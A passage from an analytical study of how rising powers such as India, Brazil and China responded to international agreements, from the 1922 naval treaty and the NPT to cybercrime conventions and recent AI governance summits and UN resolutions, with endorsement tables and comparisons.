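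Japan accepted, although it had wanted a higher ratio. It also had a grievance from the Paris Peace Conference of 1919, where the United States had overruled its request for a clause on racial equality in the League of Nations' founding document. Carnegie India's *Rising Powers and the International Order* (2022), a summary of a seminar with Mukherjee, attributes Japan's cooperation partly to a display of fairness by the United States, which offered to scrap far more warship tonnage than Japan would. Security alone might also explain Japan's acceptance, since it could hardly have won a building race against the much larger American economy, and the freeze on fortifications made its home waters safer.

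The seminar participants saw a turning point in 1924, when Congress passed a law that effectively ended Japanese immigration. But Japan signed another naval treaty in London in 1930 and did not give notice that it would leave the Washington treaty until December 1934. The Washington treaty's limits lapsed two years later. Mukherjee's account of Japanese politics fits this delay better, because in it militarists gained ground as evidence of Japan's unequal standing accumulated. Ward calls this account persuasive in his review of *Ascending Order*.

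One Japanese government accepted the battleship ratio in 1922 and a later one rejected the same ratio in 1934, so the design of the forum cannot explain both decisions.

### India, Brazil and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

In the 1950s India's leaders objected that the great powers were settling nuclear questions among themselves, and proposed that geography should count in deciding who took part in the talks. The great powers then agreed to let Homi Bhabha, the head of India's nuclear programme, preside over a 1955 conference in Geneva on peaceful uses of atomic energy. In 1962 India joined the new Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament, which also included Brazil and reported to the UN General Assembly.

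According to Carnegie India, India pursued nuclear agreements sincerely once it had this seat. The participants count the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 as a victory for the committee's non-aligned members, although American, Soviet and British negotiators settled the final text in Moscow.

The same committee then produced the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union chaired the committee jointly and wrote the main drafts of the treaty. States that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 could keep their weapons, with a general duty to pursue disarmament. All others had to renounce nuclear weapons and accept inspections, and in exchange they could expect help with civilian nuclear energy. China qualified to keep its weapons because it had tested a bomb in 1964, but India had not tested one by the cutoff and did not qualify.

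In June 1968 the General Assembly endorsed the treaty by 95 votes to 4. India and Brazil were among 21 states that abstained, and neither signed. Indian officials objected to the permanent division between two classes of state, which they later called "nuclear apartheid". India also had a security reason, since it had lost a border war to China in 1962 and would have had to forgo a weapon that China kept. The seminar participants argued that China's test did not weaken India's commitment to the international order. Even if they are right, the test made it harder for India to renounce nuclear weapons.

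India exploded a nuclear device in 1974 and tested weapons openly in 1998. Mukherjee writes that the 1974 explosion restored India's status, a claim Ward considers unproven. Supplier countries restricted nuclear trade with India after 1974, then lifted many of the restrictions in 2008, although India still had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. After more than three decades, India had obtained much of what the treaty offered without accepting its terms.

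Brazil joined in 1998, thirty years after its abstention. The treaty still had the same two classes, but in Brazil a civilian government had replaced military rule. Brazil and its old rival Argentina had also begun inspecting each other's nuclear sites, and Argentina had already joined the treaty. India's rivals, China and Pakistan, had nuclear weapons. Brazil and India had sat on the same committee, so their rivals' conduct explains their different decisions much better than the forum does.

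The treaty also counts against the simple claim that rising powers accept what old universal forums produce. India had a seat in the negotiations and could speak and vote when the text reached the UN General Assembly, yet it has refused to sign for more than half a century. The negotiating committee, founded in 1962 with eighteen member states, was neither old nor universal, and two superpowers did most of the drafting. But defending the claim on those grounds turns it into a claim about who drafts a treaty.

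Nearly every other state eventually joined, including Indonesia and South Africa, which shows that a treaty can have almost universal membership without including some of the states whose restraint matters most.

### The European Union's space code

The European Union (EU) wanted a voluntary code to reduce collisions, debris and mistrust in space. Farnsworth's *No End in Sight for Space Code* dates the proposal to 2007, and a draft followed in 2008. Under the code, governments would have avoided damaging satellites except to protect human life, reduce debris or defend themselves. They would also have shared information about their activities and consulted one another.

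The EU created and controlled a new forum for negotiating its proposed code of conduct for outer space activities. It wrote the original text without consulting the other main spacefaring powers, according to Diplomatic Courier's *New Tensions on How to Regulate Outer Space*. It then held open consultations in Kyiv, Bangkok and Luxembourg in 2013 and 2014, and revised the draft. In July 2015 it invited governments to UN headquarters in New York to negotiate the final version, and 109 states attended.

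The organisers had to turn the meeting into a discussion instead of a negotiation because delegations raised two procedural objections. *The International Code of Conduct*, a Space Review article by an American critic of the code, describes them. The first was that the General Assembly had given nobody a mandate to negotiate, although the meeting took place in a UN building with help from UN staff. The second was that, even with a mandate, the Assembly could not stop other countries from proposing rival texts.

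In a joint statement on the opening day, Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, then the members of BRICS, demanded "inclusive and consensus-based multilateral negotiations within the framework of the UN", with a clear mandate and no deadline (Meyer, 2017, *Dark Forces Awaken*). Many others agreed, and the meeting's chair judged that a General Assembly mandate had the most support as a way forward (Marchisio, 2015, *Chair's Summary*).

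Some delegations also objected to the substance. Russia, China and several developing countries feared that a reference to self-defence would help justify weapons in space. Others suspected that Western governments would use the code to limit newcomers, and compared it with the nuclear non-proliferation regime. Many wanted the code to provide for sharing knowledge and technology, a demand similar to the one for capacity-building in AI talks.

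It is hard to tell how sincere the procedural complaint was. Michael Krepon, an American arms-control analyst who supported the code, conceded in Arms Control Wonk's *Space Code of Conduct Mugged in New York* (2015) that the EU had not drafted it inclusively enough, partly because it wanted to avoid the UN's consensus rule. But he believed that Russia and China led the opposition and wanted delay. After the meeting, the EU did not ask the General Assembly for a mandate, and Meyer found no other government that had committed to taking the code forward. This gives Krepon's view some support, though a state may sincerely want an inclusive process without wanting to organise it.

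India's *Statement by Mr. D.B. Venkatesh Varma* to the Conference on Disarmament, the UN-linked negotiating body in Geneva, said that only "the right process and the right participation" could produce a code that everyone accepted. The statement contradicts Diplomatic Courier's report that India rejected the text because it was not legally binding, since India had joined its BRICS partners in calling for a voluntary code. India also wanted binding treaties, and did not want a code to replace them.

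Varma also complained that a UN expert group on confidence-building in space had left India out. India had still supported the General Assembly resolution that welcomed the group's report, although it had no part in drafting the report.

Negotiations at the UN later produced a narrower text. In June 2019, the UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space adopted 21 voluntary guidelines on the safety and sustainability of space activities after more than eight years of work (United Nations Information Service, 2019). The committee's mandate excludes military matters. All 92 members had to agree, and SpaceNews reported that approval was delayed by a year because Russia wanted seven more guidelines.

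A separate UN working group took up weapons in space, with a General Assembly mandate and meetings planned through 2028. Its first session, in April 2025, stalled over old disagreements, according to Project Ploughshares' *Open in Name Only* (2025). The group is the kind of forum critics asked for in 2015, one that many states regard as legitimate, but it has not yet settled the disputes about weapons.

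### Two conventions on cybercrime

Computer crime is a closer comparison, because two organisations founded in the 1940s both produced treaties on it. The Council of Europe's Convention on Cybercrime, or Budapest Convention, opened for signature in 2001. The Council's members drafted it with Canada, Japan, South Africa and the United States. Each party must outlaw acts such as hacking and computer fraud, give its police powers to secure electronic evidence, and help with other parties' investigations.

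The Convention on Cybercrime places the same duties on every party, and an outside state may join if all existing parties consent. It had 82 parties in June 2026, not including India (Council of Europe, *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime*, 2026).

*India and the Budapest Convention* (Seger, 2016) lists the objections Seger had heard from Indian stakeholders. He was the Council of Europe official responsible for the convention's committee and was trying to persuade India to join.

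- India had taken no part in the negotiations.
- Article 32(b) infringed national sovereignty.
- The promise of help with investigations was too weak.

Article 32(b) of the Budapest Convention allows police in one country to obtain data stored in another without asking its government, if a person with lawful authority over the data agrees. The convention's committee later explained that internet companies could not normally give this consent for their users. Kovacs, in *India and the Budapest Convention*, points out that police in a hostile state could still obtain the consent of a computer's owner and copy files from India without anyone having to tell the Indian authorities.

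Kovacs thinks the complaint about drafting is shorthand for objections to the content. Her best evidence is that in 2012 India joined a convention on tax cooperation that the Council of Europe and the OECD had developed without it. Seger adds that India sought to join a Council of Europe treaty on transferring prisoners.

India rejected the Budapest Convention, but in 2008 it amended its information technology law in ways that brought the law broadly into line with the treaty. This suggests that India objected to the treaty's cross-border powers, the European forum or both, rather than to its criminal rules.

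Some officials did care about the forum. In The Weekend Leader's *India can't be guest member of EU Budapest Convention*, Gulshan Rai, then India's cybersecurity coordinator, said of the founding members that "they will make the law and they will change the law". He was only partly right, because states that join later also sit on the convention's committee and can help negotiate additions. India also wanted a UN treaty, and Kovacs notes that joining the European one might have weakened the case for it.

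Brazil made the same complaint about drafting but later joined. EU Cyber Direct reports that Brazil first stayed out because the convention seemed biased towards the West and Brazil had not helped to write it. Brazil asked to join in August 2019 (Council of Europe, 2019) and completed its accession in November 2022. *Brazil joins Budapest convention against cybercrime* (Platonow, 2022) gives faster access to evidence held abroad as the main benefit.

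South Africa, by contrast, helped to negotiate the convention and signed it, but had not ratified it fifteen years after it opened for signature.

The UN cybercrime convention began as a challenge to the Budapest Convention. Russia circulated a draft in 2017, and in 2019 the General Assembly voted 79 to 60 to start negotiations, despite American and European opposition (Cross-Border Data Forum, *From Budapest to Hanoi*, 2025). India voted in favour and Brazil abstained. The General Assembly adopted the convention in December 2024.

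India spent five years negotiating the UN cybercrime treaty. Its submissions helped shape the wording on sovereignty over data transfers, according to Hindustan Times' *Brics backed UN cybercrime treaty at Delhi summit*. But India did not sign the treaty when it opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025. Its foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, signed it in New York on 25 September 2026, as IANS's *EAM Jaishankar signs UN cybercrime convention* (2026) reported.

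The Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* lists the other signatories. Brazil, China, South Africa and Türkiye signed on the first day, Saudi Arabia a day later, and Indonesia one day before India. The EU, Britain, France and Germany also signed, though Europe had opposed the negotiations. The United States, Japan and the United Arab Emirates are not listed. India and three other states brought the total to 95, according to РАПСИ's *Еще четыре государства подписали Конвенцию ООН против киберпреступности* (2026), a Russian legal news report.

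India's signature was a limited step because the convention needs forty ratifications to enter into force, and only Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam had ratified it by then. Hindustan Times had described several unsolved problems eleven days earlier. For instance, Indian law punishes most cybercrimes with less than three years in prison, while the convention's main cooperation rules apply to offences that carry at least four. India had also not said how it would handle requests from Pakistan or China.

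India refused one convention and signed the other, but the organisations behind them are about equally old, so age cannot explain the difference. India had helped write the UN convention, which came from a universal forum and was more protective of control over data. India's needs had also grown, as its reported losses from cybercrime tripled from 7,465 crore rupees in 2023 to 22,845 crore in 2024 (a crore is ten million). Because these factors changed together, the comparison cannot show which one persuaded India to sign.

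### Age, drafting and unequal duties

The table sorts the responses by three features that might explain them. "Equal" means the text gives every party the same formal duties, even if some would find them harder to meet.

| Agreement and state | Forum | Part in drafting | Duties | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Naval treaty:** Japan | New conference | Yes, on an American plan | Unequal | Accepted, then left |
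| **Non-Proliferation Treaty:** India | Recent committee linked to the UN | Yes, but the superpowers wrote the main drafts | Unequal | Refused |
| **Non-Proliferation Treaty:** Brazil | Same | Same | Unequal | Joined after 30 years |
| **Space code:** India, Brazil, South Africa | New process led by the EU | Consultation after the first draft | Equal | Demanded a UN mandate |
| **Budapest Convention:** India | Old regional organisation | No | Equal | Declined |
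| **Budapest Convention:** Brazil | Same | No | Equal | Declined, then joined |
| **Budapest Convention:** South Africa | Same | Yes | Equal | Signed, slow to ratify |
| **UN cybercrime convention:** India, Brazil, South Africa | Old universal organisation | Yes | Equal | Signed |

In these cases, a forum's age predicts very little about the outcome. New forums produced one acceptance and one stalled text, while old ones produced refusals, late accessions and signatures.

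Whether a state helped draft an agreement explains somewhat better whether it joins, but a role in drafting is neither necessary nor sufficient. Brazil joined the Budapest Convention without having helped draft it, and India refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty despite having a seat in the negotiations. Complaints about drafting are common partly because an official can object to the process without revealing what the government fears in the text, and many other excluded states will agree.

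Unequal duties explain India's refusal of the Non-Proliferation Treaty well, but Japan accepted a different kind of inequality in 1922. Japan received a lower number than Britain and the United States on the same scale, in a treaty it could leave, so it could hope to bargain for a better ratio later. The Non-Proliferation Treaty put India in a separate class based on a date that had already passed, and nothing India did afterwards could move it into the other class. Both institutional status theory and a bargaining theory that takes the future into account would predict that the kind India faced would offend more.

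For AI, this suggests that a rising power might accept a temporary limit with a review date more readily than a permanent list of countries that may build the most capable systems. The evidence for a general rule is thin, though, because it comes from only two treaties, one that succeeded for twelve years and one that India refused.

### What the comparison cannot establish

Disputes attract historians and journalists, while quiet acceptance, such as India's entry into the tax convention, usually gets only a brief mention. A list of well-known agreements, like the five here, will therefore exaggerate how often rising powers refuse them. Japan's naval policy and India's nuclear policy are also two of the three cases in Mukherjee's book, so they cannot serve as new tests of his theory.

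The cases also influenced one another. Some delegates distrusted the space code because they remembered the non-proliferation regime, and India's refusal of the Budapest Convention helped to create demand for a UN alternative. The eight cases in the table therefore amount to fewer than eight independent observations. They also differ in subject, decade and military danger, as well as in the three features listed. They can disprove a claim that rising powers always or never accept a certain kind of text, but they cannot show how often or how much a feature matters.

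### How AI differs

Governments owned the battleships they agreed to scrap in 1922, but private companies develop most advanced AI. A government that signs an AI agreement must therefore also make its companies comply, and a government without such companies has little to restrain. Cybercrime is the most similar to AI of the four subjects in this respect. In a 2024 investigation, police in the Indian state of Haryana asked WhatsApp for account information and received no reply, Hindustan Times reported. India needs the cooperation of American companies, and the UN cybercrime convention gives it limited help while the United States stays out. An AI treaty would have the same weakness if the United States did not join.

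Compliance with an AI agreement would also be harder to verify. A battleship takes years to build and is difficult to hide, and inspectors can measure nuclear material. A trained AI model is a set of files that someone can copy, and its dangerous abilities may appear only in careful tests. Large data centres are easier to find, which makes limits on computing power attractive to negotiators. But a cap that exempted existing facilities would fall hardest on countries that have yet to build them. Indian diplomats would recognise this structure from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which set different rules for states that had already tested nuclear weapons.

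AI also changes faster than these negotiations moved. The EU spent about eight years on a space code that never opened for signature, and the UN cybercrime convention took five years to negotiate and is still not in force. A precise limit on AI models could be out of date before enough states had ratified it.

The Budapest Convention offers one way to keep an agreement current as technology changes. Its committee issues guidance on how the original articles apply to newer problems, such as networks of hijacked computers, and the parties can negotiate additional protocols. If an AI agreement worked like this, most of its practical content would come after the founding text. A state that had missed the original drafting might then care more about having a vote in the committee that updates the rules.

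## Who endorsed what at summits, in clubs and in treaties

Between 2019 and early 2026, governments could adhere to the OECD's AI principles, join a partnership, sign a treaty or endorse a series of summit declarations. These offers came close together and concerned a single technology, unlike the agreements on warships and nuclear weapons, so one state's responses to several of them can be compared. This comparison covers eight states: China, India, Brazil, South Africa, Indonesia, Türkiye, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE).

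### Five lists of names

Organisers published full lists of endorsers for four voluntary texts. The Government of the Netherlands (2023) listed 57 endorsers of the Call to Action that closed the first REAIM summit in The Hague. The U.S. State Department's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023) lists 45 states that had joined the United States by November 2023. The official list for the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi includes 87 countries and two organisations. The Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), from the third REAIM summit, lists 45 states.

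The fifth list covers signatories to the Council of Europe's AI convention, the only binding text in the group. Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, counted 16 signatories in July 2025. None were from the "Global Majority", which they define as marginalised countries in Africa, Asia, the Caribbean, Latin America and Oceania. That definition does not clearly cover Türkiye, so the table leaves open whether Türkiye signed.

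| | The Hague 2023 (military) | US declaration 2023 (military) | Council of Europe convention, July 2025 | New Delhi 2026 | A Coruña 2026 (military) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **China** | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| **India** | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| **Brazil** | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| **South Africa** | No | No | No | No | No |
| **Indonesia** | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| **Türkiye** | Yes | Yes | ? | No | Yes |
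| **Saudi Arabia** | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| **UAE** | No | No | No | Yes | No |

Six of the eight endorsed the New Delhi text, but no more than two endorsed any other text on these lists. Türkiye did the reverse of most of the others by endorsing all three military texts but not the New Delhi one. It is also the only NATO member among the eight, and 29 of the 45 states that joined the American declaration in 2023 are now in NATO. Türkiye's choices therefore look more like those of an American ally than those of a rising power.

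South Africa appears on none of the lists, but probably not for lack of interest, since Okolo and Raji mention an AI initiative it set up while leading the G20.

A "No" in the table can mean that a government refused, did not attend or was not invited. The lists name endorsers but not invited states, so it is often impossible to tell which. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Palayer and Bruun, 2025) reports that China and India attended the second REAIM summit, in Seoul in 2024, but declined to endorse its text, and that Russia was not invited, because of its invasion of Ukraine. China also opted out at A Coruña. Vice President Kamala Harris publicly called on states to join the American declaration, so the seven rising powers missing from that list at least knew they could join without a special invitation.

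### Forums with partial lists

For other forums, published accounts name only some participants, so a state missing from the third column of the next table may still have taken part. Most of the names come from Natorski. Okolo and Raji add the non-members that adhere to the OECD principles, and Palayer and Bruun cover the two Seoul summits. Türkiye is listed under the OECD principles because it is an OECD member.

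| Forum or text | Participants | Rising powers known to take part | Known to have stayed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OECD AI Principles** | 47 in 2024 | Brazil, Türkiye | |
| **Global Partnership on AI (GPAI)** | 44 countries | India, Brazil | |
| **G7 Hiroshima Friends Group** | 54 states and the EU | India, Türkiye, UAE | |
| **Bletchley Declaration, 2023** | 28 | China, India | |
| **AI Seoul Summit ministerial statement, 2024** | 27 states and the EU | | China |
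| **Paris statement, 2025** | More than 60 | China, India, Brazil | |
| **REAIM Seoul Blueprint, 2024** | 61 at the close | | China, India |

At the civilian summits, China endorsed the Bletchley text in 2023, did not join the ministerial statement in Seoul six months later, and endorsed the texts in Paris and New Delhi. Palayer and Bruun call the reasons for its absence in Seoul unclear, and mention speculation that the summit appeared to promote a Western view of AI governance. But the Chinese company Zhipu and 15 other AI developers accepted voluntary safety commitments at the same summit. The summits were almost equally new each time, so their age cannot explain why China's position changed.

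The wording of a text can matter even when the text is not binding. Natorski notes that the United States and Britain refused the Paris statement because it referred to "inclusive and sustainable" AI. A year later both endorsed the New Delhi text, which contains neither word. Both are established powers, but a single adjective may also explain a rising power's absence from one declaration, so it is risky to read too much into that absence.

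The Council of Europe convention is a rough test of whether states that help draft a treaty go on to sign it. Five Latin American states took part in the negotiations, but according to Okolo and Raji none had signed by July 2025. The convention had been open for only ten months by then, and some of them may sign later. Still, this early result matches the older treaties, where helping with the drafting was also not enough to make states sign. The forum's European character does not completely prevent other countries from joining, since eight non-European countries have signed the Council's convention on personal data.

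Brazil's adherence to the OECD principles also counts against the idea that rising powers avoid texts written to suit great powers. An OECD government representative told Natorski that the South Korean chair had steered the negotiations towards a text that the United States could accept. The principles are voluntary and general, so Brazil risked very little by adhering to them.

The network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models and study their dangers, is the smallest of these groups. It grew out of a statement of intent at the AI Seoul Summit, which only ten states and the EU affirmed, and held its first official meeting in the United States in November 2024. Palayer and Bruun give the number of founding governments but not their names, so the network is not in the table. A government can endorse a summit declaration with one letter, but to take part in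 the network's joint testing it needs an institute, staff who understand the models and usually some access to them. These requirements would keep many states out even if the members were willing to admit them.

### New Delhi

The summit declaration was due on Friday 20 February 2026 but appeared late the next day (Nolan, 2026, *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). The Indian government announced 88 endorsers, comprising 86 countries and two international organisations (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *India AI Impact Summit*). By 24 February, Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had raised the total to 91 (IANS, 2026, *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*). The official list of 89 includes Bangladesh but not the other two, so it must date from between the announcement and 24 February.

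News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026), a report by India's public broadcaster, described the result as a broad global consensus. The declaration's endorsers cover an unusual range, including the United States and China, Russia and Ukraine, and Iran and Israel, but not Pakistan, India's main rival.

Governments on such bad terms could agree because the text committed them to so little. CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* (2026) lists the measures under seven themes, and they are voluntary platforms, principles, charters and playbooks. The governments only "take note" of several of these, which in diplomatic language falls short of support.

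Companies came closest to making a concrete promise. Leading AI developers agreed to publish anonymised statistics on how people use their systems, and to improve testing in languages and cultures that current tests neglect. Nolan quotes Mark Brakel, policy director at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, as saying that delegates had discussed child safety, national security and loss of control over AI in the corridors, but that these risks "didn't make it to the official outcome".

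The American endorsement shows how little a signature can commit a government to. Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, told the same summit that his government rejected centralised oversight of AI. India did make one consequential choice there by joining Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on semiconductor supply chains whose members include Japan, South Korea, Britain and Israel. This is not a safety commitment, but it suggests that India will enter an American-led club that offers something it needs.

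### The military texts

The American declaration on military AI lists ten measures for developing and using the technology responsibly. Washington launched it at the first REAIM summit in February 2023, and few states joined at first. Palayer and Bruun explain that some governments read a passage on AI in nuclear command and control as a way of legitimising nuclear weapons. The United States removed the passage and relaunched the declaration that November with 45 other states. Wang noted in *US-led AI declaration responsible military use sees 45 countries join, not China* that these included many key American partners in Asia and Europe.

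By the end of 2024, 58 states had endorsed this declaration. Endorsing states had also met in Washington and formed working groups on testing, on training and accountability, and on oversight. Endorsers can take part in technical exchanges that other states miss, which makes the declaration more like a club than most summit texts are.

The first REAIM text was mild. According to the Government of the Netherlands' *REAIM 2023 Call to Action* (2023), participants wanted to move responsible military AI up the political agenda, and the summit also led to an expert commission. China endorsed it. (A Reuters report in 2026 counted China out of both earlier REAIM texts, but the Dutch list from 2023 plainly includes it.)

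The Blueprint for Action from Seoul was more detailed, with 20 actions. It covered AI that helps commanders choose targets as well as weapons that fire on their own, and also preventing AI from contributing to the spread of weapons of mass destruction. Kenya and Singapore were among the co-hosts, so the organisers made some effort to share leadership beyond Europe and Korea.

Support then fell. The figures for The Hague come from Courthouse News, which counted three more endorsers than the official Dutch list, and from Natorski, who puts attendance at around 80 countries. The figures for Seoul come from the South Korean Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024), and the figures for A Coruña come from Waldersee's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026).

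| REAIM summit | States attending | Endorsers at the close | Share | Later total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **The Hague, February 2023** | About 80 | 60 | 75% | |
| **Seoul, September 2024** | More than 90 | 61 | About two thirds | 63 |
| **A Coruña, February 2026** | 85 | 35 | 41% | 45 |

Late endorsements made the drop smaller. *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, counted 40 endorsers three weeks after the A Coruña summit, and Spain's list later reached 45. Even so, the A Coruña text was the first REAIM text that neither the United States nor China supported.

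Of the 57 states on the Dutch list, 33 are also on the Spanish one. The 24 that dropped out include the United States, China, Poland, Slovakia, the three Baltic states and seven Arab states (Iraq, Jordan, Kuwait, Palestine, Qatar, Tunisia and Yemen). Twelve states are new, among them Ghana, Kenya, Pakistan, the Philippines and Senegal. China was the only one of the eight rising powers to drop out, so the decline of REAIM was mostly due to other countries. Türkiye endorsed both texts, and the other six rising powers endorsed neither.

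Several people have tried to explain the decline:

- **Transatlantic tension.** Delegates told Waldersee that strained relations between the United States and Europe had made some governments hesitate to sign joint texts. RSIS adds the dispute over Greenland.
- **Firmer content.** Yasmin Afina, a UN disarmament researcher who advised on the process, said that some states were uncomfortable with more concrete policies. The text asked for clear chains of command, and for governments to share information about national oversight where security allowed.
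- **Fear of rivals.** The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, spoke of a prisoner's dilemma, in which each government wants restrictions but does not want to be bound while its adversaries are free.
- **Lost momentum.** RSIS points out that the organisers had planned the summit for the second half of 2025 and held it late.
- **The UN alternative.** Some observers think that states now prefer to discuss military AI in the General Assembly.

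The list of states that dropped out partly fits the first explanation. Poland, Slovakia and the Baltic states depend heavily on American protection, so it would make sense for them to avoid a text that Washington had declined. This does not obviously explain why Yemen or Tunisia dropped out. Firmer content may have put some states off, but the final text was already softer than REAIM's own expert commission had recommended. RSIS notes that it left out three of the commission's five main recommendations, including a binding agreement on human control over the use of nuclear weapons. The delay can hardly have been decisive for the twelve states that joined for the first time.

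RSIS rejects the last explanation because the Netherlands and South Korea themselves sponsored the UN resolutions on military AI and meant them to complement the summits. Whatever the sponsors intended, other governments may still have found the UN text sufficient and seen no need for a second one. To find out, someone would have to ask the governments that voted for the UN resolution but did not endorse the text at A Coruña.

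### Old and new, civilian and military, clubs and universal forums

Adding up the answers in both tables can show which way of dividing the forums best separates acceptances from refusals. Some names are missing, so the lowest possible endorsement rate counts every state whose answer is unknown as a refusal, and the highest counts them all as endorsements. "Endorsement" includes joining GPAI or the Friends Group, and the American declaration counts as it stood in November 2023.

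| Type of forum or text | Number | Lowest possible rate | Highest possible rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Existing forums** | 3 | 5 of 24 (21%) | 17 of 24 (71%) |
| **New forums** | 9 | 17 of 72 (24%) | 47 of 72 (65%) |
| **Civilian texts and groups** | 8 | 18 of 64 (28%) | 54 of 64 (84%) |
| **Military texts** | 4 | 4 of 32 (13%) | 10 of 32 (31%) |
| **Clubs** | 12 | 22 of 96 (23%) | 64 of 96 (67%) |
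| **Universal forum (UNESCO Recommendation)** | 1 | 8 of 8 (100%) | 8 of 8 (100%) |

The ranges for existing and new forums are nearly the same, so these records show no sign that a forum's age matters. But the ranges are wide enough that there could still be a moderate difference in either direction.

The ranges of possible endorsement rates for civilian and military texts hardly overlap. For the two rates to be equal, nearly every unknown answer would have to be a refusal on the civilian side and an endorsement on the military side. Excluding the Council of Europe treaty, which leaves only voluntary texts, raises the lowest possible civilian rate to 32%, just above the highest possible military rate. Later endorsements of the American declaration could narrow that gap, but among these eight states the civilian-military division is clearly the most informative of the three.

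The reason is less clear. Armed forces may expect even a voluntary principle to become binding, in which case a military text would restrict them more than it appears to. But all four military texts also came from the United States or one of its partners, while the civilian texts had more varied hosts, including India. The New Delhi text is the only one that Indonesia and Saudi Arabia are known to have endorsed, and the lists don't show whether they did so because of its subject, its host or its vagueness.

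India endorsed the civilian texts of summits that Britain and France hosted, joined GPAI and entered the G7's Friends Group. But it endorsed none of the three military texts for which there is a full list of endorsers, and it declined in person to endorse the fourth. Western leadership alone therefore cannot explain its refusals. Bargaining theory can explain them fairly easily if India places a high value on freedom for its armed forces. Institutional status theory has trouble explaining why India supported both the Bletchley summit and the Friends Group, since it led neither.

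The comparison between clubs and universal forums is the weakest. All twelve texts and groups count as coming from clubs because a host chose the guests or the members controlled the terms, although the American declaration was open to any state willing to accept it. The only universal text is the UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of AI, which all UNESCO members adopted in 2021. All eight belong to UNESCO, so all eight count as endorsers. Russia and Iran also count as adopters, although Natorski describes strong opposition from both during the negotiations. A perfect score in a body that adopts texts collectively mostly reflects its procedure. Recorded votes at the UN are a better guide because they require a government to take a side.

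Twelve texts and eight states give 96 observations, but many are related, so they provide far less evidence than 96 independent observations would. Only three of the texts come from existing forums. Six of the 22 known endorsements come from one summit, in New Delhi. The three REAIM texts share organisers and guests, and a government that declines one of them is likely to decline the next for the same reason. Hosts also tend to invite governments that they expect to agree or whose presence would raise the event's standing. No statistical test could correct for all these problems with so few cases.

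### The countries outside every forum

The eight rising powers take part far more than most countries do. *Governing AI for Humanity*, the final report of a 39-member UN expert advisory body, published in September 2024, compared membership of seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN. Seven countries belonged to all of them, 68 belonged to some, and 118, mainly in the global South, belonged to none. Those 118 are about 61% of the UN's 193 members, a total given in IISD's *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Makes Proposals to Govern AI for Humanity*.

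These figures depend heavily on which initiatives the United Nations counted. It left out the UNESCO Recommendation and two 2024 General Assembly resolutions on AI. If it had included the UNESCO text, almost every country would have been counted in at least one initiative. The figures measure exclusion from smaller forums, mostly led by rich countries, and do not show that 118 governments had taken no position on AI.

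A state can also be absent because it lacks diplomatic capacity, rather than because it decided to stay away. Natorski lists differences in this capacity among the reasons some states are more active than others in the UN's AI talks. A foreign ministry with one or two officials for all digital subjects cannot follow seven processes, answer drafts at short notice and send delegations to each summit. India, Brazil and Saudi Arabia have large diplomatic services, so when one of them is missing from a list, it more likely refused or was not invited.

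Participation has widened since 2024. The New Delhi list includes many small and poor countries, such as the Gambia, Fiji, Suriname and Tajikistan. In April 2025, a summit in Rwanda produced the Africa Declaration on AI. Okolo and Raji say 49 of the African Union's 55 members endorsed it, so governments absent from Western-led forums are willing to endorse AI texts in forums closer to home.

Endorsing a text involves far less than helping to write it. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, credits India and the African Union with an active role in shaping the outcome of the Paris summit. But it also estimates that more than 100 countries have no meaningful voice in AI governance, while a few continue to set the agenda.

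## Votes at the United Nations and joint statements

Each of the 193 members of the UN General Assembly has a seat and one vote, so none needs an invitation. In a recorded vote, a government can support a text, oppose it, abstain or not vote, and the UN publishes the choice. A summit's list of endorsers does not show whether a missing government opposed the text, abstained or did not take part.

Members can also ask for separate votes on single paragraphs and explain their votes afterwards. India voted for a 2024 resolution on military AI but abstained on two of its paragraphs. It abstained because it does not accept obligations under human rights law in armed conflict, according to the Permanent Mission of India's *India's EoVs delivered at the 79th UNGA First Committee* (2024), a set of explanations of vote from the committee on disarmament. With a summit declaration, India would have had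 to accept or reject the whole text.

Votes also have weaknesses as evidence. Assembly resolutions are mostly recommendations, so supporting one usually commits a state to little. When a state does not vote, it may be avoiding the question, its delegate may have left the room, or it may have lost its vote by falling two years behind on its contributions. The Assembly also adopts many texts without a vote, so the record is the same for enthusiasts and for sceptics who did not want to object in public.

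### Resolutions adopted without a vote

The General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI by consensus on 21 March 2024, China News Service reported. The United States drafted the resolution, which concerned the use of "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI for sustainable development. On 1 July the Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on capacity-building, also without a vote. The Russian newspaper Vedomosti reports that 140 countries supported the Chinese text, but that is roughly the number of co-sponsors, not a vote count.

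Co-sponsoring is voluntary, so it is better evidence of a government's view than silence during a consensus decision. So is joining a "group of friends", an informal circle of diplomats who promote a subject at the UN. The United States and Morocco led one on AI for sustainable development, with about 70 states. China and Zambia led another on capacity-building, with about 80. A state could join both, so the difference in size is weak evidence that developing countries preferred China's offer.

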